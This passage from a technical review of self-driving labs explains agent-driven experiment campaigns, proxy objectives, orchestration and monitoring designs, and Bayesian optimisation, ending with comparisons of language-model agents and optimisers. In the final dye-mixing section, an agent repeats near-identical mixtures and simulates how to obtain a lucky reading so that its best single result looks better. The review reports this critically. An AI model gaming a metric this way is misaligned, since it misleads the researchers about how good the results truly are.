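If a prompt lists several measures, their order may influence the agent. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested Agent Laboratory, an agent system that does computational research and operates no physical equipment. When one of two accuracy measures was listed first, the system selected only that measure in all 20 experiments, whatever the other relevant measures showed. Nobody has shown that agents in physical laboratories do the same, but reordering the objectives in a prompt and comparing the resulting specifications would be an easy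 test.

Möller and colleagues report an error in the search space. Their agent was looking for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic linkers join metal-containing nodes, that might separate xenon from krypton. The campaign ran entirely in software, which assembled each framework and measured its pores. The agent specified each candidate by independently choosing one of seven connection patterns, one of 40 nodes and one of ten linkers. This gave 2,800 combinations, but each node fits only certain patterns, so the software could build only 420 of the combinations (15%).

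The campaign used 15 of its 30 evaluations on combinations that could not be built. Only one of the nine initial candidates was buildable. The optimiser partly learned from the failures which combinations would work, and 14 of the 21 candidates it chose were buildable. The agent's own program had already worked out which nodes fitted which patterns, but the specification did not include that information.

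When the operator asked whether to continue, the agent identified the invalid combinations as the main problem and proposed a new search space containing only candidates that could be built. The operator agreed. The new space had 109 candidates, and the 15 earlier successes carried over as data. All 50 new evaluations worked, but the best combined score rose only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.502.

The repair excluded six of the seven connection patterns from the search, which the success rate doesn't reflect. All 15 successes in the first campaign had the seventh pattern, and the agent built the new search space entirely from it. Neither campaign built a framework with any of the other six. The data didn't show that those six were worse, since the one buildable initial candidate happened to have the seventh pattern and the optimiser mostly stayed near it. Listing all 420 buildable combinations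 would also have prevented the failures, without dropping the other patterns.

The agent also chose how to weigh the two objectives, a selectivity score between 0 and 1 and the pore volume in cubic centimetres per gram:

combined score = selectivity^0.6 × (pore volume ÷ 10)^0.4

The winning framework had a selectivity of 0.92 and a pore volume of 2.02, for a score of 0.502. Another had a selectivity of 1.00 and a pore volume of 1.52, for a score of 0.471. If the exponents were 0.8 for selectivity and 0.2 for pore volume instead, the second framework would score higher, at 0.686 to 0.679. Both sets of exponents are defensible, so a scientist should see them before the campaign starts.

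### When the score differs from the goal

That campaign scored selectivity by pore size rather than by how well a framework separates xenon from krypton. A framework got full marks if its pores were between 3.6 and 7.0 ångströms wide, a range chosen to suit the sizes of the two atoms, and lost marks if its largest cavity was too big. Simulating how the gases stick to each framework would have been a more direct test. Möller and colleagues therefore present the result as a demonstration that an agent can repair a search space, not as a discovery of good materials.

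Nearly all campaigns use a stand-in of this kind, because the real goal is slow or expensive to measure. Even the colour-mixing loss is a stand-in if the aim is a colour that looks right to people, since equal distances in red, green and blue values don't correspond to equal differences in appearance. The stand-in becomes a problem when a recipe can improve the score without getting closer to the goal.

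One documented case comes from a physical electron microscope. Pratiush and colleagues wanted sharp images of the atoms in gold nanoparticles and let an optimiser adjust seven lens settings. One score was contrast, the variation in brightness across the image divided by the average brightness. This was a sensible choice because sharp images tend to have high contrast, but the combination of settings with the highest contrast gave an out-of-focus image in which the rows of atoms were not visible. Another combination gave slightly lower contrast and showed the rows clearly.

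The researchers found this because they were also optimising a second score, which measured the strength of repeating patterns in the image. A campaign on contrast alone, which they didn't run, would have ranked the blurred setting above the sharp one. The second score was also unreliable by itself, since the image that scored highest on it in their simulations was noisy and full of artefacts. The two scores worked better together because they failed in different cases. A pair that shared a weakness would not have helped.

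An optimiser is good at finding such errors for the same reason it is good at finding improvements. Suppose a recipe's score equals its true quality plus an error that depends on the settings. The optimiser receives only the total, so a gain from the error counts as much as a gain in quality. If the error changes smoothly with the settings, the surrogate model learns it as a trend, and the optimiser proposes settings further in the direction in which the error raises the score. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the same settings produce the same error.

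Picking the best of many candidates adds to the problem, even when the errors follow no trend. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls this the "overfitting tax": the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely the winner's score is too high. If the scores of 30 equally good recipes have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring recipe will be overrated by about two points on average. With 100 recipes, it will be overrated by about two and a half.

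The standard remedy for optimising a proxy is to test the real goal at the end, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends. In a battery project described by Wakabayashi and Otsuka, a robot mixed electrolytes and an optimiser searched for high conductivity, which is quick to measure. The researchers then built complete cells with the selected mixtures. If those cells had performed badly, the researchers would have learned that conductivity was a poor guide, but only after spending the budget on it.

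It may be better to measure the real goal during the campaign as well. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) presents an optimiser that uses cheap intermediate measurements to decide which samples should go on to the next stage. Across a wide range of scenarios, it found better solutions than an optimiser that used only the final measurement, and found them sooner. The cheap measurements help here because the workflow still includes the final one, which can correct them.

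Wakabayashi and Otsuka also recommend a pilot run before any long campaign, to check the equipment, the logging and the score calculation in different parts of the search space. A laboratory could use the same run to measure both the score and the real goal for a few very different recipes. If the recipes rank differently on the two measures, the objective needs changing before the campaign starts. Agreement is encouraging, but it may not hold for the recipes the optimiser ends up at, which will probably be more extreme than those in the pilot.

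## Handing the campaign from the agent to the optimiser

Once the protocol and the optimiser file exist, the agent still has to set up and submit the campaign before experiments start. In the colour-mixing campaign, Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the agent a single prompt, and it loaded the laboratory, registered the protocol and submitted the 30 experiments, in that order. The order matters because EOS can't check a protocol against equipment it hasn't loaded or run a campaign of a protocol it hasn't registered.

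### What the agent submits

An older edition of the manual, UNC Robotics' *The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS)*, prints a short campaign submission for the same laboratory. It contains the campaign's name, the protocol to run, an owner, a priority, the total number of experiments, the number to run at once, the target colour, and a switch called "optimize". When the switch is on, the user supplies some of the open settings, such as the target colour, and EOS gets the rest from the protocol's optimiser. When it is off, somebody has to supply all of them.

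The agent hands over the campaign by submitting it with "optimize" switched on. The orchestrator and the optimiser can then run all 30 experiments, even if the conversation that started the campaign ends.

### The loop without the language model

EOS starts a campaign executor, the part of the orchestrator that launches each experiment in turn. It also starts the optimiser as a separate process, which, according to EOS's manual, can run on a more powerful computer than the orchestrator's. An optimiser has to offer two main functions, "sample" and "report", and the loop alternates between them:

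1. The executor calls "sample", and the optimiser returns ten values, each labelled with the task and setting it belongs to. The first ten sets come from the initial design and the rest from the surrogate model.
2. The orchestrator puts the values into the protocol, adds the target colour, finds free devices and runs the tasks.
3. The scoring task calculates the loss.
4. The executor sends the settings and the loss to the optimiser through "report". The optimiser adds them to its data and refits the surrogate model.
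5. The executor starts the next experiment, unless the campaign has reached its total.

No step calls a language model. This works only if each experiment leaves the laboratory ready for the next one, which is why the colour protocol ends by emptying, cleaning and storing the beaker. In the virtual laboratory, the cleaning station erases the beaker's stored data. A real station might leave some dye behind, and the optimiser would then record the darker colour as a result of the new settings.

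Running one experiment at a time also avoids competition for equipment. EOS normally releases a device as soon as a task finishes. With three experiments running, one could claim a colour station after the robot arm has delivered another experiment's beaker there but before mixing starts. UNC Robotics' *Scheduling* describes a "hold" setting that keeps the station reserved until the next task in the same experiment takes it over. Nobody is watching for such conflicts once the agent has handed over the campaign, so the protocol has to prevent them.

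### The result, and how hard the problem was

The campaign's best colour was [1,1,1] against the target of [2,2,2], and by the agent's account it was close to that by experiment 16. When the researchers asked for the best result, the agent reported a loss of 0.00392. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the loss as the Euclidean distance between the two colours, but with each channel on a scale from 0 to 1, that distance is larger:

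√(1² + 1² + 1²) ÷ 255 ≈ 0.0068

The match is as good as reported. The reported figure, 1/255, is the root mean square of the three differences. Dividing the distance by the largest possible distance, from black to white, gives the same number. Angelopoulos, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS)*, describe the distance in their earlier version of the task as "normalized", so the figure was probably calculated this way here too.

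The target was easy, though. One of the four ingredients is black, and a perfectly black mixture, [0,0,0], would have had a loss of only 2/255, or 0.0078. A recipe with plenty of strong black therefore comes close to the target, and it can't overshoot by much because no colour is darker than black. The agent's own analysis fits this explanation, since the five best recipes all had black at full strength, while the strengths of cyan and magenta varied widely.

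Less dark colours were harder to match in 2025, when Angelopoulos and colleagues ran three campaigns of 150 experiments each in an earlier version of the virtual laboratory. For a dark blue target, (11, 25, 82), the optimiser found (11, 26, 82). For a green one, (14, 107, 20), its best was (38, 99, 27), about 26 units away on the 255-point scale. The near-black campaign finished 1.7 units away with a fifth as many experiments. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2025 score also penalised using a lot of colour, so a poorer match that used less colour could score better. Still, 16 experiments shouldn't be taken as typical for a ten-variable problem, because the figure comes from one simulated campaign, and a repeat with a different initial design might have needed more or fewer.

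### La Agente Óptima

EOS's developers wrote its campaign loop once, and every campaign uses it. In La Agente Óptima, which Möller and colleagues described in September 2026, a language model writes a new loop for each campaign. The system has to work with quantum-chemistry software, a robot that mixes liquids and a flow reactor, which have little in common. Writing a new loop lets the agent fit it to the interface each one already has.

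The specialist agent writes the program and saves it with operating instructions in a workspace that the scientist and the coordinating agent can also open. Each agent has its own context (the text a model reads before it responds), so details of the code don't crowd the chemistry out of the coordinating agent's context. The specialist also keeps notes on coding problems it has solved, for use in later campaigns.

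The separate optimiser service, BO-MCP, stores each campaign's specification, suggestions and results in a database. Agents can reach the service through MCP and ordinary programs can use a web interface, so the campaign program can get its next suggestion without a language model.

In one simulated campaign, for example, the system searched 364 candidate phosphine ligands, molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and adjust its behaviour, for small ones with suitable electronic properties. The specialist wrote the program, then tested it by checking that the code compiled, running a whole throwaway campaign with invented results, and doing one real calculation on a very small molecule. The coordinator then launched the program, which first evaluated eight ligands that the agent had chosen as a starting set. After that, the program requested suggestions from BO-MCP two at a time, ran the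 calculations and submitted the results. When it had evaluated 20 suggestions, it paused the campaign and exited.

When the operator asked how much further to go, the coordinator recommended 10 more ligands because improvement was slowing. The operator chose 20. A second run of the program gave BO-MCP the campaign's identifier and continued from the 28 existing results. All 48 calculations succeeded. The second run added only about 7% to the hypervolume, a measure of how good and how varied the best trade-offs are, so the coordinator's advice looks reasonable in hindsight.

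### How control returns to the agent

While the program runs, the coordinator can be idle or discussing something else with the scientist. A monitor reads each new line of the program's output and picks out progress reports, alerts and heartbeats, which are regular signals that the program is still working. The monitor's message triggers a new model call if the coordinator is idle; otherwise, it is added to the text that the model reads at its next call. The complete log stays in the workspace, and the agent opens it only when it needs the details.

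This arrangement stopped a faulty campaign in another computational test, a search through 1,512 molecules for the smallest gap between two energy levels. During the campaign's third run, calculations began to fail. After three failures in a row, the agent wrote that this was a pattern and that it would stop the campaign if another calculation failed. The next one did, so the agent created a file named STOP in the workspace. The program halted before requesting another suggestion, exported its records and paused the campaign. Later, when the operator asked for a simple calculation on water, the agent found that the failures had occurred because the software was trying to use a graphics processor that the computer didn't have.

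The monitor can also fail. In the phosphine campaign, it stopped reporting after four lines although the program was running normally. The part of the program that ran the calculations was capturing their printed output, and because two calculations could run at once, it captured the progress messages as well. The agent found the cause only after the operator asked about the missing messages. The heartbeats meant to distinguish a slow program from a dead one didn't help, because they depended on the same output. An alarm for missing heartbeats would have helped, as would comparing the monitor's messages with the number of results in BO-MCP.

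The monitor also passes on routine events. In the energy-gap campaign, the agent responded to 89 monitor events while the program attempted 44 calculations, or about two responses per calculation. In the phosphine campaign, it responded once for every two calculations. Some of these responses let the agent notice a run of failures, but many of the others must have been to routine progress reports.

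The published design of the EOS agent includes no such monitor. When the scientist asks a question, the agent resumes and queries the orchestrator's database, to which it has read-only access. It can then report which tasks have finished, what is delaying the others and whether the loss is still falling. If an experiment fails at 2 a.m. and the scientist first asks about it at 9 a.m., the agent does not detect the failure until then.

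### State and restarts

A campaign's state is whatever a program would need to continue it. The essential parts are the specification, the settings tried so far and their results. The surrogate model is not essential, because the optimiser can refit it from those data.

| | EOS | La Agente Óptima |
|---|---|---|
| What runs the loop | The orchestrator, with the same code for every campaign | A Python program that the specialist writes for the campaign |
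| Where the state is | The orchestrator's database and file store | BO-MCP's database for the optimiser, the workspace for code and logs, and the platform's own software for the equipment |
| What survives a restart | Experiment progress, results and output files | The whole optimisation record, which a new run of the program picks up by its identifier |
| What reaches the agent during the loop | Whatever it looks up when the scientist asks | Filtered messages from the monitor, and any log it opens |
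| Model calls during the loop | None, unless the scientist asks something | At least one for each monitor event that the agent answers |

Keeping the state in a database matters because results held only in memory are lost when the process stops. The sample optimiser in EOS's manual, which picks recipes at random, keeps its results this way, in an ordinary list. EOS has its own copy of the results, so a restarted campaign doesn't have to depend on the optimiser's memory. BO-MCP stores the results and also the optimiser's state, including how the optimiser generated each suggestion and which random seed it used.

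Two programs may also try to change a campaign at once, for example when the campaign program submits a result just as the agent pauses the campaign. To handle this, BO-MCP gives each campaign a version number that goes up with every change. If two changes collide, BO-MCP accepts the first and rejects the second, and the sender of the rejected change has to read the new state and try again. If a network fault blocks the reply to a "pause" request, the sender can safely repeat the request, because BO-MCP treats pausing a paused campaign as a success.

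BO-MCP defines a "failed" status, but the current software never sets it. If a campaign program crashes before it can pause the campaign, the recorded status presumably remains "running", and somebody has to check whether the campaign is actually still running.

The two designs also differ in what happens if the agent's software stops. The EOS agent runs separately from the orchestrator, so the loop should continue, and another assistant can look up the campaign through the tool server that UNC Robotics' *MCP Server* describes. In La Agente Óptima, the coordinator launches the campaign program as a background task, so restarting the coordinator's software would probably stop the loop too, though the results up to that point would be safe in BO-MCP. The database does not restore the physical state of the bench in either design, so if the power fails while a robot arm is carrying a beaker,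 a person still has to find out where the beaker is.

### Why the repetitive work stays outside the language model

An agent could run the loop itself, using separate tool calls to request a suggestion, start the experiment and report the result. Thirty experiments would take at least 90 calls, and the model normally rereads the growing conversation at every step. If each experiment adds one page and the model rereads everything once per experiment, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 pages. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. In the phosphine campaign, this discount cut the input cost from about $31 to under $6.

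The EOS agent needed an average of 6.6 reasoning steps to write the colour protocol and its optimiser file, then a few tool calls to hand over the campaign. Running 300 experiments instead of 30 would not have required any more reasoning steps or tool calls.

Möller and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the work, using GPT-5.4 for the agents. One task was to find the highest point of a six-dimensional function with many misleading local peaks, where a perfect score is 1. The other was to find the best conditions among 1,728 chemical reactions whose yields were already known. They ran each version three times per task, with 60 evaluations per run.

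The most informative comparison is between two versions of a single agent using BO-MCP. The agent averaged 0.557 on the mathematical function when it wrote a program to run the loop, but 0.319 when it made every request itself, which also used about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). On the reactions, both versions found a yield of at least 90% in all three runs, taking an average of 38 evaluations with the program and 45 without it.

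The reason the scores differ isn't obvious. An agent that copies every number correctly gives the optimiser the same data as a program would, so the optimiser should make equally good suggestions. Möller and colleagues point to the burden of turning each suggestion into an evaluation and each result into a submission. But each agent also designed its own campaign, and some may have chosen better optimiser settings. Three runs are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

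Adding the specialist raised the average on the mathematical function to 0.770, the best of any version. This version also used slightly more tokens than the call-by-call agent, at $1.61 per run against $1.42. So taking the loop out of the language model doesn't guarantee a cheaper campaign, at least at 60 evaluations. Writing and testing the program is a fixed cost that a longer campaign would spread over more experiments.

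A program also applies the same rules to every experiment, and anybody can read them. But if it converts a unit wrongly, it does so every time, whereas an agent handling each result might notice the problem or might introduce a new mistake.

EOS does offer an optional optimiser in which a language model still suggests some of the experiments. At each step, UNC Robotics' *Beacon Optimizer* chooses at random between the Bayesian method and a language model that reads the recent results and suggests settings. With the default even odds and two initial experiments, a 30-experiment campaign would get about 14 recipes from the language model. If the model doesn't produce a valid suggestion, the Bayesian method supplies one.

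## How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next experiment

In the colour-mixing campaign, the optimiser received only ten settings and one loss per experiment, and from experiment 11 onwards it used these data to choose each new recipe. Torresi and Friederich call Bayesian optimisation the most widely used algorithm for this task. A surrogate model predicts the result of each untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score, and the recipe with the best score is tested next.

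### The Gaussian process

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Suppose the only open setting is the mixing time. Before any experiment, many smooth curves could describe how the loss depends on it. After an experiment at 20 seconds, only the curves that pass near the measured loss remain plausible. At any other mixing time, the average of these curves is the predicted loss and their spread is the uncertainty. The spread is small near 20 seconds and grows further away.

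A formula called the kernel controls how fast they fan out. It gives the covariance of two experiments, which measures how strongly their results should go together. A common choice is:

covariance = v × exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two experiments' settings, v is the variance of the loss before any data, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which results stay similar. Results one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. Software usually fits the length scales to the data, often with a separate one for each setting. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise rescaling the settings first. Otherwise a pressure in the hundreds of thousands of pascals would far outweigh a concentration that runs from 0.1 to 0.2 in the calculation of d.

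Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, give the predicted mean μ and variance σ² for a candidate x. With a constant starting expectation m, they are:

μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = v − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

- m is the loss expected before any data, and y − m lists how far each measured loss was from it.
- k lists the covariances between the candidate and each past experiment. The ᵀ turns the list into a row so that it can multiply a table.
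- K is the table of covariances between every pair of past experiments.
- s² is the variance of the measurement noise. I is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the noise adds only to each experiment's covariance with itself.
- ⁻¹ is the inverse of a table of numbers, which plays the part of division.

The prediction is therefore the starting expectation plus a weighted sum of past surprises, with the most weight usually on nearby experiments.

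With one past experiment, the formulas reduce to simple arithmetic. Suppose m is 0.50, the starting standard deviation is 0.20 (so v is 0.04), the length scale is 10 seconds, and a noise-free experiment at 20 seconds gave a loss of 0.20. At 25 seconds the correlation is 0.88, so the prediction is 0.50 − 0.88 × 0.30, or about 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.09. At 40 seconds the correlation is only 0.14, so the prediction is 0.46. The standard deviation is still about 0.20 because the experiment gives almost no information about a mixing time so far away.

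### Choosing between two candidates

Expected improvement is the standard starting point for scoring candidates. Yu and colleagues trace it to early work by Mockus and by Jones, Schonlau and Welch. If a candidate beats the best loss so far, the improvement is the difference. If it doesn't, the improvement is zero. Averaging over everything the surrogate model considers possible gives, for a loss to be minimised:

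EI = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (b − μ) ÷ σ

The best loss so far is b. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of that distribution's bell curve at z.

In an invented example, the best loss so far is 0.20. The surrogate model predicts a slight improvement for candidate A, with fairly little uncertainty, and a worse result for candidate B, with much more uncertainty.

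| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| z | 1 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 0.20 | 84% | 37% |
| Average gain if it does | 0.026 | 0.103 |
| Expected improvement | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| Confidence bound, weight 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

For A, the formula gives 0.02 × 0.841 + 0.02 × 0.242, or about 0.022. For B, it gives −0.05 × 0.369 + 0.15 × 0.377, or about 0.038. The optimiser therefore tries B, although B's predicted result is worse than the laboratory's best so far. B probably won't beat that best result, but if it does, the improvement would be, on average, about four times as large as if A did.

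The probability of improvement rule, which goes back to Kushner, counts only the chance of improvement, so it would pick A. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that it can pick experiments too close to what already works because it ignores the size of the gain.

The confidence-bound rule is simpler. For a quantity to be minimised, it picks the candidate with the lowest value of:

bound = μ − κσ

With the weight κ set to 1, the bounds are 0.16 for A and 0.10 for B, so this rule also picks B. The candidates tie at a weight of about 0.54, and the rule picks A below that. Anyone copying this weight from another campaign should check the formula, because Yu and colleagues use β for the weight in one place and for its square in another. A beta of 4 could therefore mean a weight of 4 or 2. The EOS colour-mixing file sets beta to 1, which means a weight of 1 under either convention.

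Both rules choose the next experiment without accounting for how its result might improve later choices, because planning several steps ahead takes a lot of computation and relies on an approximate model. Yu and colleagues think planning ahead may be worthwhile when a laboratory can run very few experiments.

### The first experiments

Random sampling is the simplest initial design, but it leaves gaps. If ten random experiments cover a range of mixing times, any given tenth of that range has a 35% chance of containing none of them. *mlr3mbo* (2026), which describes an optimisation package, explains two methods that spread experiments more evenly. A Latin hypercube divides each setting's range into as many intervals as there are experiments and puts exactly one experiment in each interval. A Sobol sequence is a fixed mathematical pattern of points that fills the whole space more evenly than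 random points do.

The advantage of an even design can be small. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) compared the three methods on a four-dimensional mathematical function and found that both even designs saved roughly 1.4 to 2 experiments compared with random sampling, regardless of the acquisition function used afterwards. An even design is worth using because it requires nothing extra, but a random start is unlikely to ruin a campaign with few settings.

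### Noisy measurements

Most real measurements vary when repeated. In *Bayesian Optimization for Intrinsically Noisy Response Surfaces*, van Beek (2025) gives this noise and tight budgets as reasons why methods developed for computer simulations do not transfer directly to physical experiments.

The Gaussian process accounts for measurement noise through s². If the measurement at 20 seconds has a noise standard deviation of 0.10, the prediction there is 0.26 instead of the measured 0.20, because part of the good result may have been luck. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.09. A second reading of 0.20 would move the prediction to 0.23 and cut its standard deviation to 0.07. Repeating a recipe can therefore be sensible, and BayBE lets its optimiser do so by default.

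If s² is zero, the predicted curve has to pass through every measurement, including those with large random errors. If s² is too large, the curve smooths out real differences. As a rough guide for results rescaled to a variance of 1, Wakabayashi and Otsuka say that a noise variance between 0.001 and 0.01 corresponds to a scatter of about 3% to 10%, and 0.1 corresponds to about 32%.

Noise also affects expected improvement, because the best loss so far may be a lucky reading. Suppose the recipe that gave 0.20 in the illustration has a true loss of 0.24, and the predictions for A and B stay the same. The expected improvement over 0.24 is 0.060 for A and 0.055 for B, so the choice switches to A, the safer candidate.

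*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) extends expected improvement to noisy measurements. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) recommends the knowledge gradient, which scores an experiment by how much it is expected to improve the best predicted value rather than the best measured value. An older EOS example uses a noisy version of expected improvement, so laboratories can already use this method without writing their own code for it.

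### Constraints and categories

A scientist who knows a constraint in advance can limit the optimiser's search to recipes that satisfy it. Qin and colleagues, for example, capped the combined volume of the three dyes at 250 microlitres, the total volume of each mixture.

Other constraints become known only during the campaign, such as which mixtures solidify before the robot can measure them. A second model can estimate the probability that a recipe will work, and the optimiser multiplies the recipe's acquisition score by that probability. If A is certain to work and B has a 50% chance, B's score falls from 0.038 to 0.019 and the optimiser chooses A. B would need a chance of at least 57% to be chosen. Where a failure could damage equipment, Wakabayashi and Otsuka prefer to set a minimum probability of success, which excludes risky recipes however high their scores. These methods depend on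 recording failures as failures, because entering a failed measurement as a bad result lowers the predictions for similar recipes that may be good.

Categorical choices such as catalysts need different treatment because the kernel works with distances, and there is no obvious distance between two catalysts. The simplest encoding gives each option its own column of zeros and ones, which makes all of them equally far apart. In Wakabayashi and Otsuka's example, the solvents methanol and ethanol may behave alike while water behaves differently, but under this encoding a result in methanol is no more informative about ethanol than about water.

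A latent-variable model learns the distances between options from the results, placing options with similar effects close together. This requires data that a short campaign may not have. Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign had five photocatalysts and 23 experiments, which is fewer than five per catalyst on average. In a campaign of that size, it is probably safer to base the distances on chemical descriptors chosen beforehand.

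Some settings matter only when another setting has a certain value. In the colour-mixing file, for example, a colour's strength matters only if the recipe includes that colour. An ordinary kernel treats two recipes without yellow as different if their yellow strengths differ. Special kernels ignore the inactive setting, so the optimiser can learn from both recipes as if they were the same.

### Several objectives

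When a campaign has several objectives, the optimiser can fit a separate Gaussian process to each. It then needs a way to score a candidate that might improve one objective but worsen another, and hypervolume provides one. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area the results cover on a chart, measured from a reference point that represents the worst acceptable outcome.

Suppose a campaign has found one recipe with 60% yield and 90% purity and another with 80% yield and 70% purity. With a reference point of 50% for both measures, the first recipe covers a rectangle of 10 × 40 and the second one of 30 × 20. The rectangles overlap by 200, so together they cover a hypervolume of 800. A new recipe with 70% yield and 85% purity would raise it to 950. One with 85% yield and 55% purity would raise it only to 825, although it would have the highest yield so far. Expected hypervolume improvement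 averages such gains over the possible results, as expected improvement does for a single objective.

The reference point affects the choice. If the scientist set the minimum purity at 60%, the recipe with 85% yield would add nothing. The method avoids fixing weights for the objectives, but someone still has to set the reference point before the search.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a physical campaign that used this approach to make palladium films, aiming for high conductivity and a low processing temperature. The campaign used a separate model for each objective. They consider separate models safer than a joint model when data are scarce, although a joint model can use links between the objectives.

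Separate models can also help when there is only one objective. Qin and colleagues' optimiser predicted the absorbance at each of three wavelengths and then calculated the distance from the target. A mixture with too much blue and one with too little can be the same distance from the target, and a model of that distance alone would not distinguish them.

### Experiments in parallel

If several experiments run at once, the optimiser has to choose some of them before earlier results arrive. Choosing the highest-scoring recipes would often produce near-copies, because recipes similar to a promising one also score well.

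The optimiser can get round this by using the variance formula, which contains the settings of past experiments but not their results. With the kernel fixed, it can calculate, before an experiment finishes, how much that experiment will reduce the uncertainty. Suppose B is running and a similar recipe, C, also has a predicted loss of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Considered alone, C would have an expected improvement of 0.038, and the optimiser would run it at the next free station. But if B will reduce C's standard deviation to 0.05, and the optimiser provisionally assumes that B's result will match its prediction, C's expected improvement falls to 0.004 and the optimiser picks A instead.

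Since B may not match its prediction, many programs draw several plausible results for the unfinished experiments and average over them. Others score the whole group together. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a distributed search for organic laser materials that filled in plausible results for running experiments and updated its ranking whenever a real result arrived. Without this updating, a laboratory has to wait for the slowest experiment in each group while other equipment stands idle.

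A spray-coating system that processed up to four samples at once used a simpler method. It rotated among four rules, three that used the confidence bound with different weights and one that filled gaps in the search space. Different weights tend to select different recipes, but they can select the same one.

### What the method assumes

The confidence-bound rule has a mathematical guarantee. If the results behave as the Gaussian process assumes, the average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks towards zero as the campaign continues. The guarantee requires a weight that grows with time. For a choice among 1,728 recipes at 95% confidence, the formula that Yu and colleagues give sets the weight at about 6 by experiment 30, whereas the EOS file sets it at 1. A typical campaign also ends long before such long-run guarantees are informative, and its success depends on how well the assumptions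 fit the laboratory.

The most basic assumption is smoothness. Ordinary kernels assume that similar settings give similar results, and that the length scale is the same across the search space. A reaction that suddenly clogs its tube above a certain concentration breaks this assumption. The surrogate model may fit a gentle slope across the jump and underestimate the uncertainty on both sides of it.

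This shows up in the record as similar recipes with very different results, and as measurements far outside their predicted ranges. A laboratory can check for the second sign by saving each prediction before the experiment runs. If the ranges include measurement noise, about one result in 20 should fall more than two standard deviations from its prediction, and five in 20 would be a clear warning.

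A better description of the settings can sometimes restore smoothness. Wakabayashi and Otsuka also report a search for nickel-titanium alloys that measured distances between settings using the square root of the heating time and the inverse of the temperature, because these match the physics of the process. The search approached the best value within about 15 steps, while the ordinary version had not reached it after 30.

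If the fitted length scale is too long, the model's uncertainty about distant regions is too low and the search can get stuck. This may have happened in one of Qin and colleagues' physical campaigns, where the later wells were almost uniformly red and the final error was about five times that of their first campaign. The researchers knew the campaign had failed because they had made the target themselves and knew that a match existed. When the optimum is unknown, a run of similar recipes with no improvement could mean either that the search has succeeded or that it is stuck in the wrong place. A few experiments far from the current best would help to show which.

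The standard model also assumes that noise is random, equally large everywhere and free of drift. But instruments drift and reagents age, as Chen and colleagues point out, and the model usually has no setting for time. If the measured loss rose by 0.002 per experiment because of drift, ten experiments would cancel the whole improvement predicted for A. The optimiser would attribute the change to the recipes tried most recently. It could not easily separate drift from the recipes' effects, because the widely spread experiments come first and the concentrated ones later.

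Drift shows up as a run of late results that are all worse, or all better, than predicted. Repeating one reference recipe at intervals gives stronger evidence, because its true result should not change. When noise is uneven, repeats agree well in one part of the search space and poorly in another. Models exist for both problems, but Wakabayashi and Otsuka report that there have been few systematic demonstrations of drift-aware methods in materials laboratories.

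Finally, the search space has to contain a good recipe. If a limit excludes it, the best recipes tried may cluster near that limit. If the space omits an important variable, such as humidity, repeats of the same recipe may disagree for no visible reason. The space may also lack a good recipe if the best result is poor and expected improvement is close to zero everywhere, meaning the model predicts little gain from any recipe in the space. If nobody listed the right catalyst, the record may contain no sign of the omission, and noticing it takes knowledge of the chemistry.

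## Tests of language models against Bayesian optimisers

Several studies in 2026 let language models choose experiments and compared the models with Bayesian optimisers, random selection or human chemists. The models usually did well, especially early in a campaign. It is hard to tell how much of their lead came from good choices, because most of the comparison methods were simple or had a poor start.

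### The dye-mixing comparison

Only the dye-mixing experiment of Qin and colleagues ran both methods on the same physical equipment. The researchers made three random mixtures, measured how much light each absorbed at three wavelengths, and used the readings as targets. For each target they ran one campaign led by an optimiser and one led by Claude Opus 5. A mixture matched the target if all three readings were within the plate reader's stated accuracy of the target values.

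| Target | Experiments to match: optimiser | Experiments to match: agent | Final error: optimiser | Final error: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The agent matched every target first, and it was the only one to match target 3. On target 2, however, the optimiser finished with half the agent's error. For that target, a laboratory that needs an acceptable recipe quickly would choose the agent, while one that wants the best recipe after 48 experiments would choose the optimiser.

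The agent could not use what it knew about dyes, because the prompt called the volumes x and the absorbances y and never mentioned colour. Its advantage seems to have come from the models it fitted. It wrote Python code to try straight lines and several kinds of curve that rise and then level off, and it changed its approach when a fit was poor. Absorbance roughly follows such a curve, since more dye absorbs more light until the reading saturates. The curve has only a few unknown numbers, so a handful of experiments can determine it, whereas a Gaussian process has to learn the shape from the data. This approach would probably help less with a reaction whose yield follows no simple formula.

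Later in each campaign, the agent decided that most of the remaining error was measurement noise. It then repeated nearly identical mixtures in the hope of a lucky reading, and on target 3 it ran simulations to work out how to get one. The final errors in the table are the best single readings, so they make a method that retests its best mixtures look more accurate than it is.

The agent and the optimiser differed little in cost and speed. In each five-minute round, the agent took an average of 19 seconds to choose a mixture and the optimiser took 16. The three agent-led campaigns cost $20.83 in model fees.

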